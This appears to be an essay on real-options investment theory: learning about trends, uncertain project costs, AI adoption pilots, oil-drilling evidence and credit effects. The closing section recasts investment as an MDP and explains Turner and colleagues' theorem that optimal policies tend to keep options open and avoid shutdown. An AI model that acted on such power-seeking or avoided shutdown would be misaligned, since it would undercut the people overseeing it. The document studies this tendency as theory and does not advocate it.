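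According to Roche's *The Optimal Value of Waiting to Invest* (2003), his 2002 working paper found that learning can raise or lower the value of the opportunity, compared with an investor who never revises her belief. He also found that, at any given belief, an investor who learns always commits at a lower project value than one who never does. The middle rows of the table agree with this, but the case of almost no volatility is a counterexample.

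Klein's comment appeared in the same journal as the original article, *Investment Timing Under Incomplete Information*. Directly after it, Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2009) published an erratum pointing out a mistake in their proof of Theorem 5.1. Their two general claims about the effect of an uncertain trend cannot stand as stated. Klein's objection does not affect their result that the threshold depends on belief, or another result about volatility.

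### When volatility lowers the value of the opportunity

When the trend has to be learned, the opportunity is not always worth more at a higher volatility σ. Roche explains that higher volatility raises the value of waiting directly, as it does when the trend is known, but also slows learning, which lowers the value of waiting. The direct effect was always larger in his simulations, but Décamps and colleagues studied what happens close to the threshold and found that it isn't always larger.

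In the example, suppose the project is worth $200, costs $100, and is equally likely to have a trend of zero or 4 per cent. With almost no volatility, the investor soon learns the trend. She then invests if it is zero, gaining $100, or waits if it is 4 per cent, and her opportunity is worth $104.40 on average. With a volatility of 20 per cent it is worth only $101.30, because she can no longer learn the trend in time to decide whether to wait. With a volatility of 40 per cent it is worth more than $120. She knows even less about the trend in that case, but the larger swings in the project's value more than make up for it.

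With a known trend, higher volatility made the opportunity less valuable only if the investor was averse to risk or could lose the opportunity at a barrier. If the investor has to learn the trend, higher volatility can reduce the opportunity's value even when neither condition holds.

Song, Wang and Yang (2014), in *Learning, pricing, timing and hedging of the option to invest*, add risk aversion. Their investor receives income from the project and can insure only part of its risk in financial markets, so she still bears the risk of a poor trend after she invests, and she saves more as a precaution. In their numerical results, a less certain estimate of the trend delays investment, and so does higher volatility. Better estimates make both the opportunity and the finished project more valuable to her. Only the part of volatility that is specific to the project makes the trend harder to estimate,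 because she can see how the market has moved and subtract its effect from the project's income.

### Keeping the project instead of selling it

The builder in the first example can sell the house on completion, so the trend matters to her only while she waits. Gierens and Neumann consider a firm that keeps the project and collects its profits forever. The firm sees current profits but doesn't know their trend, so it doesn't know exactly what the project is worth even on the day it invests.

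They prove that the firm should invest when yearly profit reaches a threshold that depends continuously on its belief about the trend. This threshold falls as the firm becomes more optimistic, whereas in the model of Décamps and colleagues it rises. In one of their examples, the project costs $100, the interest rate is 5 per cent, volatility is 10 per cent and the trend in profits is either −5 or 3 per cent. The threshold is $10.92 a year if the firm is sure that the trend is bad and $5.77 if it is sure that the trend is good.

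The two papers are consistent. Good prospects make the firm demand a larger premium, but they also make each dollar of current profit worth much more. A profit of $5.77 growing at 3 per cent is worth $288, so the optimistic firm still waits until the project is worth 2.88 times its cost, while the pessimistic firm invests at 1.09 times.

Gierens and Neumann also prove that a firm that doesn't know the trend never does better than one that learns it at the start and acts on it. The dispute between Klein and Décamps and colleagues involves a different benchmark, a firm that is certain the trend equals its average. In Gierens and Neumann's numerical examples, being told the trend is worth less than a tenth of the project's cost, and less still when the firm would soon have learned it anyway. In every case they computed, faster learning made the firm wait in more situations, because it learned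 more from each month of waiting.

Evidence of a high trend can also be a reason to stop waiting if the trend is in a cost. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023) consider a government that can pay once for a permanent cut in emissions. The damage done by each unit of pollution has a trend of either +α or −α, depending on whether global warming or technical progress dominates, and the government learns which by watching the damage. It should act as soon as its confidence in the upward trend exceeds a threshold that rises over time.

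Basei and colleagues interpret this as growing reluctance to rush as information accumulates, but the formula for the belief suggests a simpler reason. Random shocks pull the typical path of the damage below its average, so with the two trends at +α and −α, the same level of damage is stronger evidence of an upward trend the later it occurs. A government that is 70 per cent confident of an upward trend after twenty years therefore faces less damage per unit of pollution than one that is equally confident after two years, and has less to gain from acting at once.

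### A project that turns bad unseen

In all these models the trend is fixed, so an investor who watches long enough will learn it. Ryan and Lippman (2005), in *Optimal Exit from a Deteriorating Project with Noisy Returns*, let the trend change. Their project makes money on average at first, but at a random moment the owner cannot observe, it begins to lose money on average and never recovers. The owner sees only the total return so far, which also fluctuates at random, and can abandon the project for good at any time.

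The owner keeps track of the probability that the project is still good. This probability falls steadily with time, because the change becomes more likely to have happened, and it also moves up or down with each surprise in the returns. Ryan and Lippman prove that the owner should leave when it first falls to a critical level, p*. (Their abstract refers to the probability of the low state, which must be a slip, since that probability would have to rise.)

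Suppose the project earns $10 a year on average while it is good and loses $10 a year once it has turned bad. The switching rate h is 10 per cent a year and the interest rate is 4 per cent. If returns had no noise, the owner would see the change at once and leave, and the project would be worth $71 at the start. If returns were so noisy that they revealed nothing, the owner could use only the time elapsed to decide when to leave. After about seven years, the probability that the project was still good would fall below 50 per cent and it would start to lose money on average. The owner would leave then, and the project would be worth $28 at the start.

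Other volatilities lie between these extremes. As σ rises, the project becomes less valuable and p* rises towards 50 per cent, so the owner needs less evidence of decline before leaving. More noise can never help, because the owner of a less noisy project could do as well as the owner of a noisier one by adding random numbers to the accounts. When there is little noise, it can be worth staying on at an expected loss, because the next few months of returns will show whether the project has really turned. With more noise, the expected loss over those months is the same but the owner learns less from them.

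Ryan and Lippman also found that making the bad state worse can benefit the owner if it is already bad enough. This is probably because a steeper fall in returns is easier to detect, so the owner loses more per month but for fewer months.

*Incomplete Information and Irreversible Investment*, a working paper on how much capital firms choose to hold, reaches a similar result about noise. When investment is irreversible, a firm does best to do nothing within a range of conditions, and noisier information narrows this range.

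Volatility has the opposite effect on an owner who knows how profits behave over time. For example, suppose a business's yearly profit fluctuates with no trend and the interest rate is 4 per cent. The owner sees the current profit exactly and can close the business for good at no cost. If profit typically moves by $2 over a year, the owner should stay until the business is losing $7.07 a year. If it typically moves by $4, that limit doubles to $14.14, because a recovery from any given loss is more likely. In Ryan and Lippman's project, the random part of the returns does not help predict future profits, so more of it does not make recovery more likely. It only makes the decline harder to see, and the owner should leave on weaker evidence.

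## Projects that reveal information only once begun

The widget firm, the owner of the oil lease and the investor who inferred a trend from past prices could all learn while they waited. A drug company can find out whether a new drug works only by running trials. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) studies projects of this kind and finds that uncertainty can be a reason to start them.

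His firm knows what the finished project will be worth but faces two kinds of uncertainty about what it will cost. Technical uncertainty is about how much time, effort and material the work will take, and the firm can resolve it only by doing the work. Input-cost uncertainty is about the price of labour and materials, and about regulations that change how much of them the project needs. These prices and regulations change whether or not the firm is building.

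### The same odds, learned in two ways

In Pindyck's first example, a project is worth $2.80 when finished. Its first phase costs $1, after which the project is equally likely to be complete or to need a second phase costing $4. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so the NPV is −$0.20. But a firm won't spend $4 to get $2.80, so it will abandon the project if it needs the second phase. Starting is therefore worth half of $2.80, minus the $1 cost of the first phase, or $0.40.

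Starting is worthwhile only because the cost is so uncertain. If the second phase were certain to cost $2, the expected total cost would still be $3 and the firm would lose $0.20. If the second phase cost either $1 or $3, the firm would quit if the cost turned out to be $3, and would lose $0.10 on average. Waiting doesn't help in any of these cases, because nothing changes while the firm waits.

In the second example, input costs are uncertain. A project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next year it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal odds. The interest rate is zero. A firm that invests now gains $0.20. A firm that waits will invest only if the cost falls, and gains $1.20 half the time, or $0.60 on average. The firm should therefore wait, even though the NPV of investing now is positive.

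The two projects also differ in their costs and payoffs, but changing only where the first project's information comes from isolates the effect of the information's source. Suppose another company will publish test results next year that show whether the second phase is necessary. A firm that waits for the results will build only if the project costs $1, so it has a 50% chance of gaining $1.80. Waiting is worth $0.90, more than the $0.40 from starting now. The odds haven't changed, but the firm no longer has to pay $1 to learn whether it needs the second phase.

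### A cost that changes as the work proceeds

Pindyck's full model combines the two kinds of uncertainty. Let K be the expected cost of finishing the project and s the rate at which the firm spends money on it, up to some maximum. Then

dK = −s dt + τ√(sK) dz + γK dw

where dz and dw are independent random shocks. (Pindyck writes I for s and β for τ.) On average, each dollar spent lowers the remaining cost by a dollar. The second term is technical uncertainty, which disappears when the firm stops spending. The third is input-cost uncertainty, which doesn't.

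The best rule is to spend at the maximum rate when K is below a critical level, K*, and to spend nothing when K is above it. A higher K* therefore means the firm is more willing to invest, whereas a higher threshold for a project's value means it is less willing.

If there is only technical uncertainty and interest is zero, the critical level has an exact formula:

K* = (1 + ½τ²)V

Suppose the standard deviation of the total cost is half of its expected value, which Pindyck regards as not unusual. Then τ² is 0.4, and the firm should start a project even if it expects to spend up to 1.2 times V, the value of the finished project. If the expected remaining cost, K, later rises above the threshold K*, the firm abandons the project for good, because the estimate can't improve while nobody is working.

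If only input costs are uncertain and the interest rate is zero, the firm never invests, because it loses nothing by waiting for the cost to fall further. With interest at 5 per cent, a finished project worth $10 million and spending of at most $2 million a year, Pindyck's solutions for K*, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

| Technical uncertainty (τ) | No input-cost uncertainty | γ = 10% a year | γ = 20% a year | γ = 50% a year |
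|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 3.4 |

The first figure is below $10 million because the firm receives the project only on completion. The kind of uncertainty that increases down each column makes the firm more willing to start, while the kind that increases across each row makes it less willing. Yet both kinds make the opportunity more valuable, because the firm can refuse to pay a high cost.

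Uncertainty about input costs usually has the larger effect. A τ of 1, meaning a standard deviation as large as the expected cost, raises K* by about half, while a γ of only 20 per cent cuts K* by nearly half. Pindyck therefore expects uncertainty to depress investment in most large industrial projects, with research and development (R&D) as the likely exception.

### Nuclear plants in 1982

Pindyck applies the model to US nuclear power at the end of 1982, three years after the Three Mile Island accident, when expected building costs had risen sharply. He values a kilowatt of capacity at about $2,000. The average plant was expected to cost $1,435 per kilowatt and take ten years to build.

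To estimate technical uncertainty, he uses the variation in expected costs between plants. The standard deviation was 46 per cent of the average, or 17 per cent after a regression controlled for differences such as size and region. For input costs, he uses the year-to-year changes in the average estimate, which give a γ between 7 and 20 per cent. Most of this fluctuation came from unpredictable changes in regulation. The table shows the highest expected cost per kilowatt at which a utility should build.

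| Technical uncertainty | No input-cost uncertainty | γ = 7% | γ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $1,550 | $1,250 | $870 |
| 17% of cost | $1,610 | $1,290 | $890 |
| 46% of cost | $1,880 | $1,510 | $1,030 |

(Pindyck's working paper prints lower figures in the four cells that combine both kinds of uncertainty. They appear to rest on a boundary condition that holds only without technical uncertainty. The figures here follow his equations, to the nearest $10.)

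Without input-cost uncertainty, utilities should have built the average plant. With a γ of 7 per cent, they should have waited unless technical uncertainty was near the top of its range. With a γ of 20 per cent, they should have waited in every case, and should have stopped work on a typical plant that was a quarter finished, because the remaining $1,076 per kilowatt was too much to spend. Pindyck thinks this may justify some of the cancellations of the time. One utility abandoned a plant that was 35 per cent complete, and another abandoned one that was more than 90 per cent complete. The second decision is consistent with the model only if the expected cost of the remaining work had grown enormously.

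This is an illustration, not a test of how utilities decided. Pindyck has only six years of data for γ, and he assumes that a utility can stop and restart construction for free. He gets the 20 per cent figure by supposing that people expected costs to rise by 5 per cent a year. But the model has no such trend, and rising costs would have been a reason not to delay.

### Research and pilot plants

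Crouzet and Eberly (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, use Pindyck's model to explain why American R&D spending holds up better in recessions than spending on equipment and buildings. Both rise and fall with the economy, but the correlation with output is 0.45 for R&D and 0.73 for equipment and buildings. Uncertainty tends to rise in recessions. In the model, higher uncertainty makes firms postpone a project if most of the uncertainty comes from outside the project, and start it sooner if most of the uncertainty can be resolved only by doing the research.

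The model fits the pattern, but Crouzet and Eberly don't measure how much of the uncertainty in actual projects is technical. Other economists have attributed the same pattern to the cost of adjusting research budgets. Ross, Fisch and Varga (2018), in *Unlocking the value of real options*, offer more direct evidence from 551 divisions of manufacturing firms. They find that uncertainty prompts firms to invest in R&D, within limits that depend on factors affecting their ability to learn, such as the skills of their staff.

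A firm can also gain information by building a small version of a project first. The American steelmaker Nucor built a pilot plant in 1989 to try out a new way of casting thin slabs, and began building more such plants in 1992, after the first had succeeded. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (Kwon and Lippman, 2010) models a choice of this kind. The firm doesn't know whether the technology is profitable, and the pilot's profits are a noisy signal. The firm should expand when it is confident enough of success, quit when it is pessimistic enough, and otherwise keep the pilot running.

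Here too, two kinds of uncertainty have different effects. Doubt about the technology makes a pilot worth running, because a firm that is nearly sure of the answer at the start has little to learn from one. Noise in the profits makes the pilot less informative. Kwon and Lippman prove that with more noise, the firm needs less confidence to expand and less pessimism to quit. The time to a decision at first grows with noise, because evidence comes in more slowly, but it can shrink at high levels of noise as the firm gives up on learning.

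In these models the pilot has a fixed size. In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (2024), by contrast, the firm learns faster by investing more, so it must weigh quicker learning against sinking more money into what may be a bad project.

### Firms adopting AI while models improve

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) considers a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. The setup has two dates, and by the second the firm will know how good the best available AI has become, whichever option it chose.

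The firm's surplus in each period is its capability multiplied by the quality of the AI it uses. In Tewari's numerical example, the best AI today has a quality of 1 and the firm's capability is 0.8. If the unit of money is $1 million, full deployment costs $2 million, earns $0.8 million in the first period, and raises the firm's capability to 1.0. But the installed system is tied to today's models and suppliers, so it captures only a share, ρ, of any later improvement. A pilot costs $120,000 and earns nothing, but it raises capability to 1.2 and leaves the firm free to deploy at the second date or not at all. Waiting is free and leaves capability at 0.8.

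Tewari uses separate parameters for expected progress and uncertainty about progress. The expected quality of AI at the second date is μ, and σ sets how widely the improvement may vary around its average.

When μ is 1.8, σ is 0.45 and ρ is 20 per cent, deploying now loses $98,000 on average. A firm that waits will deploy later only if the quality of AI exceeds 2.5, which is unlikely, so waiting is worth $14,000. After a pilot, a quality of 1.67 is enough to justify deploying, and the pilot is worth $117,000. In the next table, σ stays at 0.45 and μ varies.

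| Expected quality of AI (μ) | Best choice if the system captures little later progress | Share of progress (ρ) above which to deploy now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | wait | never |
| 1.4 | wait | 66% |
| 1.8 | pilot | 48% |
| 2.4 | pilot | 73% |

A firm whose system would capture 60 per cent of later progress should deploy now if μ is 1.8, but should run a pilot if μ is 2.4. The faster expected progress raises the value of deploying now from $206,000 to $548,000, but it raises the value of the pilot by more. The firm has the same motive as the Manhattan landowner, who left her plot empty because she expected rents to rise, and this motive would exist even without uncertainty.

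More uncertainty can have the same effect. With μ at 1.8, doubling σ to 0.9 leaves the value of deployment at $206,000, because gains and losses in later quality cancel out. The value of waiting rises to $101,000 and the value of the pilot to $252,000, so the firm should now put off committing and run the pilot instead of only waiting.

Uncertainty can also weaken the case for a pilot over waiting. With μ at 2.4, the pilot is worth $716,000 more than waiting if progress is certain, but only $566,000 more if σ is 0.45. A firm that has run the pilot will very probably deploy, so it gains little from the right to refuse, much less than a firm that has only waited.

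Tewari's pilot also differs from Nucor's in revealing nothing. It makes the firm better at using AI by a known amount, and with μ at 1.8 it would be worth $32,000 even if progress were certain. News about AI arrives whether or not the firm runs the pilot, like news about input costs, and so favours delaying deployment. Tewari notes that a real pilot might also show whether the planned use is viable, which would add the kind of value that Pindyck's first phase has.

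These results are theoretical, and Tewari, who works for a firm that invests in AI companies, chose the numbers so that each option would be best in some cases rather than estimating them from data. The finding that uncertainty does not change the value of deployment also assumes that an early adopter has no further choices. If the adopter could switch off a disappointing system, or pay again for a much better one, uncertainty would make early deployment more valuable too.

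Tewari predicts that greater uncertainty about AI progress will reduce full deployments and may increase pilots, but doesn't test this. The closest evidence in the paper is a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, which found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a widely used assistant came out in late 2022. They attribute the cut to the option to wait. The finding concerns investment in general, so it doesn't show whether those firms were running pilots in the meantime.

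## Oil wells in Texas: do firms wait when volatility rises?

An oil well is about as close as a real investment comes to the project in McDonald and Siegel's model, where higher volatility raises the investment threshold. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Kellogg (2014) used wells drilled in Texas between 1993 and 2003 to test whether higher volatility makes firms wait, and whether they wait as much as they should under the theory.

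To drill a well, a firm must rent a rig, pay a crew and cement steel pipe into the ground, and it recovers almost none of that money if the oil price then falls. It can usually postpone the well, because the oil will still be there next year. Once oil is flowing, the pressure in the reservoir largely determines the flow rate, so the firm, unlike the flexible firms in Hartman and Abel's work, can't gain much from volatility by pumping more when the price is high. Texan drillers are also too small to affect the world oil price, so a fall in their drilling cannot have caused the volatility.

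Kellogg studied only infill wells, which are new wells in a field that already produces oil, and only in fields with a single operator. A single operator has no reason to hurry before other firms drain the reservoir, or to wait and learn from their wells. The sample contains 1,150 wells, about nine a month, with an average cost of $386,501.

A driller is also unsure how much oil a well holds. Production records for 160 of the wells vary widely. Kellogg estimates that the typical well yields only about a fifth of the mean, while a few yield many times more. Only drilling can reveal how much a well holds, so this is technical uncertainty in Pindyck's sense.

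### Reading expected volatility from option prices

Firms act on the volatility they expect, which no statistical office records. Option prices provide an approximate measure, because an option to buy oil futures at a set price costs more when traders expect larger price movements.

The economist Fischer Black's 1976 formula links an option's price to volatility, and the other inputs can be observed in the market. Suppose oil futures trade at $20 and interest rates are close to zero. A three-month option to buy at $20 should cost $1.24 if volatility is 31 per cent a year and $1.59 if it is 40 per cent. If the option sells for $1.59, traders are in effect expecting volatility of 40 per cent. Economists call this the implied volatility.

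A well produces oil for years, so Kellogg wanted the expected volatility of the price for delivery in 18 months. Options with 18 months to run traded on only 18 days in an average year, so he used options with 60 to 180 days to run to estimate one-month volatility. He then multiplied the result by the usual ratio of 18-month to one-month futures price volatility, because prices for later delivery move less.

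This works only if the ratio is stable. The ratio was nearly identical before and after 1999, even though the overall level of volatility rose substantially. The one-month estimates average 30.83 per cent, close to the 31.07 per cent average for the actual volatility of one-month futures prices.

### Measuring how strongly firms respond

In Kellogg's model, a firm with a possible well looks each month at the oil price, the daily rent of a rig, expected volatility and its own estimate of how much oil the well would yield per dollar of drilling cost. It drills if that yield exceeds a trigger. The trigger plays the part of the investment threshold, and it rises with volatility. In a version of the model that includes the production records, the average trigger is about one barrel for every $14 of drilling cost, or roughly 28,000 barrels for a well of average cost. (These are discounted barrels,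 so oil that comes up later counts for less.)

Kellogg can't see the yields that firms expected from wells they didn't drill, so he assumes that expected yields vary at random from month to month and across prospects. He estimates their average and spread along with the firms' response to volatility. The trigger has no exact formula, so a computer has to solve the Bellman equation at 1,875,000 combinations of price, rig rent, volatility and yield, and solve it again for each candidate response.

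An example with invented figures shows how drilling records can reveal firms' response to volatility. Suppose that in a given month half of all prospects are expected to yield less than 10,000 barrels, and about 2.0 per cent are expected to yield more than the 28,000 that triggers drilling. This assumes that the logarithm of expected output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. Volatility then rises enough to raise the best trigger by 10 per cent. Only 1.2 per cent of prospects now exceed it, so drilling falls by 38 per cent. If firms took account of only half the rise in volatility, their trigger would rise by about 5 per cent and drilling would fall by 21 per cent, and if they ignored it, drilling wouldn't change.

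Kellogg summarises firms' response to volatility in one coefficient, which is 0 if they act as though volatility never changed and 1 if they respond exactly as they should in theory. His main estimates are close to 1, so Texan drillers cut back by about the right amount when option traders expected a more volatile oil price. Kellogg also calculates that ignoring changes in volatility would have cost them a significant amount of money. Implied volatility fits their behaviour better than measures based on past price movements, which suggests that they were looking ahead.

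The estimate is less precise than one might expect from 1,150 wells, because every prospect faces the same oil price and volatility in a given month. The evidence therefore comes from one eleven-year history of a single market. The model also has to assume what firms forecast for the oil price, and allowing for error in that forecast roughly triples the margin of error around the coefficient. A firm with a different forecast would have a different trigger, and this difference could be mistaken for a response to volatility.

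The result concerns two of the four measures in the first section, the threshold and the chance of committing soon. Kellogg didn't test whether volatility makes firms drill less in the long run, and the theory doesn't require that it does.

Later work suggests that the finding is not limited to the 1990s. *Uncertainty and investment* uses weekly counts of rigs drilling for oil in the United States since 2012, after horizontal drilling and fracking had transformed the industry. It also measures uncertainty from option prices, and finds that greater uncertainty significantly reduces drilling.

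### Is it waiting, or the cost of borrowing?

Few firms sell a product with its own options market, so studies of other industries usually measure uncertainty by how much a firm's share price moves. *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics* (Bloom, Bond and Van Reenen, 2007) used this measure and examined how much British manufacturers invest when demand for their products grows. If uncertainty raises the threshold for investing, a given increase in demand should bring fewer projects up to it. Going from the lower quartile of uncertainty to the upper quartile typically halved the first-year response of investment to demand growth.

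Volatility might also discourage investment by making loans more expensive, even if firms ignored the value of waiting. Gilchrist, Sim and Zakrajšek (2014) argue in *Uncertainty, Financial Frictions, and Investment Dynamics* that this is the main way uncertainty affects investment.

Suppose a firm borrows $100, and its assets will be worth either $150 or $110 when the loan falls due, with equal odds. The lender is sure to be repaid. If the assets will instead be worth $180 or $80, their average value is still $130, but a lender who is owed $100 will lose $20 half the time. Leaving interest aside, the lender will ask the firm to promise $120 instead. That alone doesn't hurt the shareholders. They used to keep $50 or $10 and now keep $60 or nothing, which is $30 on average either way.

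But bankruptcy is expensive. If legal fees and forced sales use up $20 of the assets, the lender recovers only $60 in the bad case and must ask for $140. The shareholders' average falls to $20, so the investment becomes less attractive even to a firm that could not have waited.

Gilchrist and his coauthors measure uncertainty by the daily movements of a firm's share price, after removing those that reflect the wider market. They compare this with the firm's credit spread, the extra interest its bonds pay over a safe loan. Their data cover 1,124 large American firms from 1973 to 2012. When a firm's volatility was 10 per cent higher, say 33 per cent instead of 30, its credit spread was about 7 per cent wider, after allowing for its profits and debts. The difference falls to about 2 per cent after also allowing for credit ratings, industry and conditions that affected all firms at once.

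Firms also invested much less when their volatility rose, but most of this effect seems to occur through credit spreads. When Gilchrist and colleagues control for spreads, the link between volatility and investment becomes much weaker, while investment still responds strongly to spreads.

This seriously challenges studies that rely on share prices, but it is not decisive, because share-price movements over a quarter describe the recent past, whereas a credit spread reflects what lenders expect. If spreads predict future volatility better, they will also pick up some of the effect of waiting. This is a real possibility, since Kellogg found that drillers respond more to expected volatility than to past volatility.

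Kellogg's model contains no lenders, and its firms discount the future at the same rate however volatile the oil price is. If volatility had also raised actual firms' borrowing costs by much, they should have cut drilling by more than the model recommends, and the coefficient should have been well above 1. The estimate is near 1, so a large credit effect is unlikely in this sample. It is still possible, because firms might have paid too little attention to the value of waiting while higher borrowing costs reduced drilling enough to make up the difference.

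Credit should matter more to small firms with large debts. Fillebeen's (2016) doctoral dissertation, *How Do Small Players Deduce Beliefs about Uncertainty?*, applies a model like Kellogg's to such firms, the shale-oil producers of Texas between 2009 and 2015. These firms are heavily exposed to short-run prices because their wells earn most of their revenue within two or three years. Fillebeen considers Kellogg's fixed ratio between short-term and long-term volatility too restrictive and estimates long-term volatility from options of every available maturity and exercise price. The response coefficient is 1.08 in the Eagle Ford basin and 1.04 in the Permian.

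Permian drillers also faced uncertainty about the local price of their oil. The oil had to travel to Cushing, Oklahoma, the delivery point for futures contracts, and when output exceeded pipeline capacity, the local price fell below the Cushing price by an unpredictable amount. Fillebeen finds that drillers responded to this risk too.

So even firms that depended on borrowing responded roughly as they should under the theory of waiting, and there was little sign that credit had an additional effect. But Fillebeen says that credit was lax in those years and expected defaults were low. The coefficient might have been higher if lenders had been nervous, as they were in 2008.

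The two explanations can both hold. In Gilchrist and colleagues' model, irreversibility makes waiting valuable and also reduces what a lender recovers from a bankrupt firm's equipment. Pindyck's steel plant, for example, is both risky to build and poor security for a loan because it is hard to resell in a slump. Gilchrist and colleagues' simulations include both effects, and credit greatly amplifies the fall in investment. Their evidence covers large firms across the economy, while Kellogg's covers small, separate projects in one industry, so waiting could explain most of the response in Texas oil fields and credit most of it elsewhere.

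### Mines give a less tidy picture

Gold mine owners face a different decision. They can close a mine when the gold price is low and reopen it later, but both steps cost money. Higher volatility should therefore make them slower to close an open mine, since the price may soon recover, and slower to reopen a closed one. In *When are real options exercised?*, Moel and Tufano followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 and found that the chance of a mine being open depended on the level and volatility of the gold price, interest rates and features of the mine itself, much as the theory predicts.

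But in the published article, Moel and Tufano (2002) also found that closures depended on characteristics of the firm and its management that a strict real-options model leaves out. *Uncertainty and investment* describes their evidence on volatility as mixed. This may be partly because they measured volatility from past prices.

Studies of copper mining contradict each other. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares Canadian copper mines' investments in new capacity with the trigger prices implied by the theory, and finds that the theory explains the size and timing of those investments well. But Slade (2018) estimates a structural model of decisions to open copper mines and finds that greater uncertainty encouraged investment and lowered the price threshold for many mines.

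Copper mines differ from oil wells in ways that could explain Slade's result. A mine takes years to build, so a firm that waits for a high price may start production long after the price has fallen. A firm that starts early can abandon the half-built mine if the outlook worsens, which limits its loss, and it will be ready to sell if prices soar. With enough of this flexibility, a wider range of future prices could be a reason to start building. Infill wells offer much less flexibility, which makes them a clean test of the theory, but the results may not apply to other investments.

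### Volatile prices under familiar rules

Kellogg tested how drillers responded to changes in volatility that they could follow in market prices. Unlike McDonald and Siegel, he lets σ change over time, but it follows a fixed law that the firm knows, along with the laws for oil prices and rig rents. In some versions of the model, firms can expect volatility to return to normal after a surge. Unlike the investors in Bernanke's thesis, firms never have to work out whether the laws themselves have changed.

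The American ban on exporting crude oil comes closer to a change in the rules. It dated from the Nixon era and had little effect for decades. According to Fillebeen, it became binding in August 2013, after shale output had grown, and pushed the domestic oil price below the world price. Fillebeen estimates that this distorted the revenue of shale producers by $10.7 billion, but does not test whether they postponed wells in the hope that Congress would lift the ban. Drillers could use option prices to see how far traders expected the domestic price to move, but not how much of that movement would come from a repeal and so be likely to last.

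## An artificial agent that can commit or keep its choices open

To find the best drilling trigger, Kellogg used a computer to solve the Bellman equation for every combination of oil price, rig rent, volatility and yield. A computer scientist would solve a small Markov decision process (MDP) in the same way. An investor's problem can therefore be restated as an artificial agent's problem with few changes, but volatility has no obvious place in the restated version.

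### The investor's problem as an MDP

In *Solving optimal stopping problems with Deep Q-learning*, Ery and Michel (2021) model the choice of when to exercise a financial option as a Markov decision process. The state records the date, the current prices and whether the holder has already exercised the option. The agent can continue, which earns no reward, or stop, which earns the option's payoff and moves the agent to an absorbing state with no further rewards. They train a neural network to estimate the value of each action in each state, and the agent stops when stopping has the higher estimate.

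A firm's opportunity to invest fits the same form. The table translates it, using the widget factory as the example.

| Investor's problem | In an MDP | Widget factory |
|---|---|---|
| Unexercised option | a state in which the agent can still commit | no factory yet, and a price of $100, $150 or $50 |
| Irreversibility | no action leads back from the committed states | nobody can turn the factory back into money |
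| Sunk cost | a one-off negative reward for committing | −$800 |
| Cost of waiting | rewards missed in the meantime, and discounting | $100 of sales lost, less $72.73 saved by paying later |
| Volatility (σ) | how widely the transition probabilities spread the next price | even odds of $150 and $50 |

An MDP has no separate parameter for volatility (σ), so a modeller has to change the transition probabilities to raise it. For a project with no trend and 20 per cent volatility, a one-year step could multiply the value by 1.22 with 45 per cent probability, or by 0.82 with 55 per cent probability. At 30 per cent volatility, the factors become 1.35 and 0.74. These are two different MDPs, each with fixed transition probabilities, just as McDonald and Siegel compare two firms whose σ differs permanently.

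The agent doesn't have to know σ in advance. *Reinforcement Learning in Real Option Models* (Dianetti, Ferrari and Xu, 2026) studies a firm whose profits depend on a fluctuating indicator and which can leave the market for a lump sum. The classical rule is to leave when the indicator falls to a certain level. Calculating that level requires the trend, the volatility, the discount rate and the profit function. Firms often estimate these badly, and they may change over time, so the paper's algorithm learns the level by trial and error instead.

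A strict threshold makes such learning difficult, because an agent that always leaves at the same point never learns what would happen if it left at another. Dianetti and colleagues therefore add a bonus for randomness, so the agent leaves with some probability at a range of levels. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the best boundary approaches the classical threshold. The trend and volatility in their model are unknown but constant, so the agent learns a law that does not change over time.

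### The theorem on keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, suppose that we know an agent's environment but not its goal, whereas an investor wants money but doesn't know what prices will do. They ask which actions would be best for most goals, where a goal is a reward function that gives every state a number.

In the paper's main example, an agent starts at a fork, where it can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down permanently. Once it leaves the fork, it cannot return. Beyond its entrance, each room has an upper and a lower state, and the agent can move between them. It can stay in any of these states indefinitely except the left room's upper state, which it must leave after one step.

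The agent can do everything in the right room that it can do in the left room, and more. Suppose the lower-left state gives a reward of 1 and all other states give none, so that left is the best choice. If we swap the rewards of the two rooms, state by state, right becomes the best choice. The same swap turns every reward function that makes left the best choice into one that makes right the best choice.

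The reverse is not true. Suppose the reward is 1 in the upper-left state, 0.8 in the upper-right state and 0 elsewhere. An agent that goes left can collect the 1 only every other step, for an average of 0.5, so in the long run it does better by going right, where it averages 0.8. After the exchange, the reward in the upper-right state is 1, and the agent should still go right.

Turner and colleagues turn this into a definition of "most". They take any reward function and list every version made by rearranging its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every such list, at least as many versions favour the first as favour the second. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have none, the list has eight versions, one for each state. Three favour left, three favour right, one favours shutdown, and one makes no difference because it rewards only the fork.

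*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an example in which shutdown is the best choice. Shutdown has a value of 3, the upper and lower states on the left have a value of 2 each, and those on the right have a value of 1 each. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes going right the best choice, and swapping it with one of the 2s makes going left the best.

The general theorem says that the action that leaves more possibilities tends to be optimal, whatever the discount factor, if two conditions hold. First, the agent's options after that action must include a copy of its options after the other action. An option here is a pattern of discounted visits to each state, and a copy is the same pattern with some pairs of states swapped. Second, the agent must have no other way of reaching the states that lie beyond each action.

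Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V* − R]

Here γ is the discount factor, V* is the optimal value of the state and R is the reward for being there. The formula subtracts R because the agent cannot change where it already is. The fraction converts a discounted sum into an amount per step, and the average is taken over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 0.50, because the agent receives the same random reward at every step. The lower-right state has a power of 0.67, the average of the larger of two random rewards. When γ is 0.9, the lower-left state has a power of 0.59.

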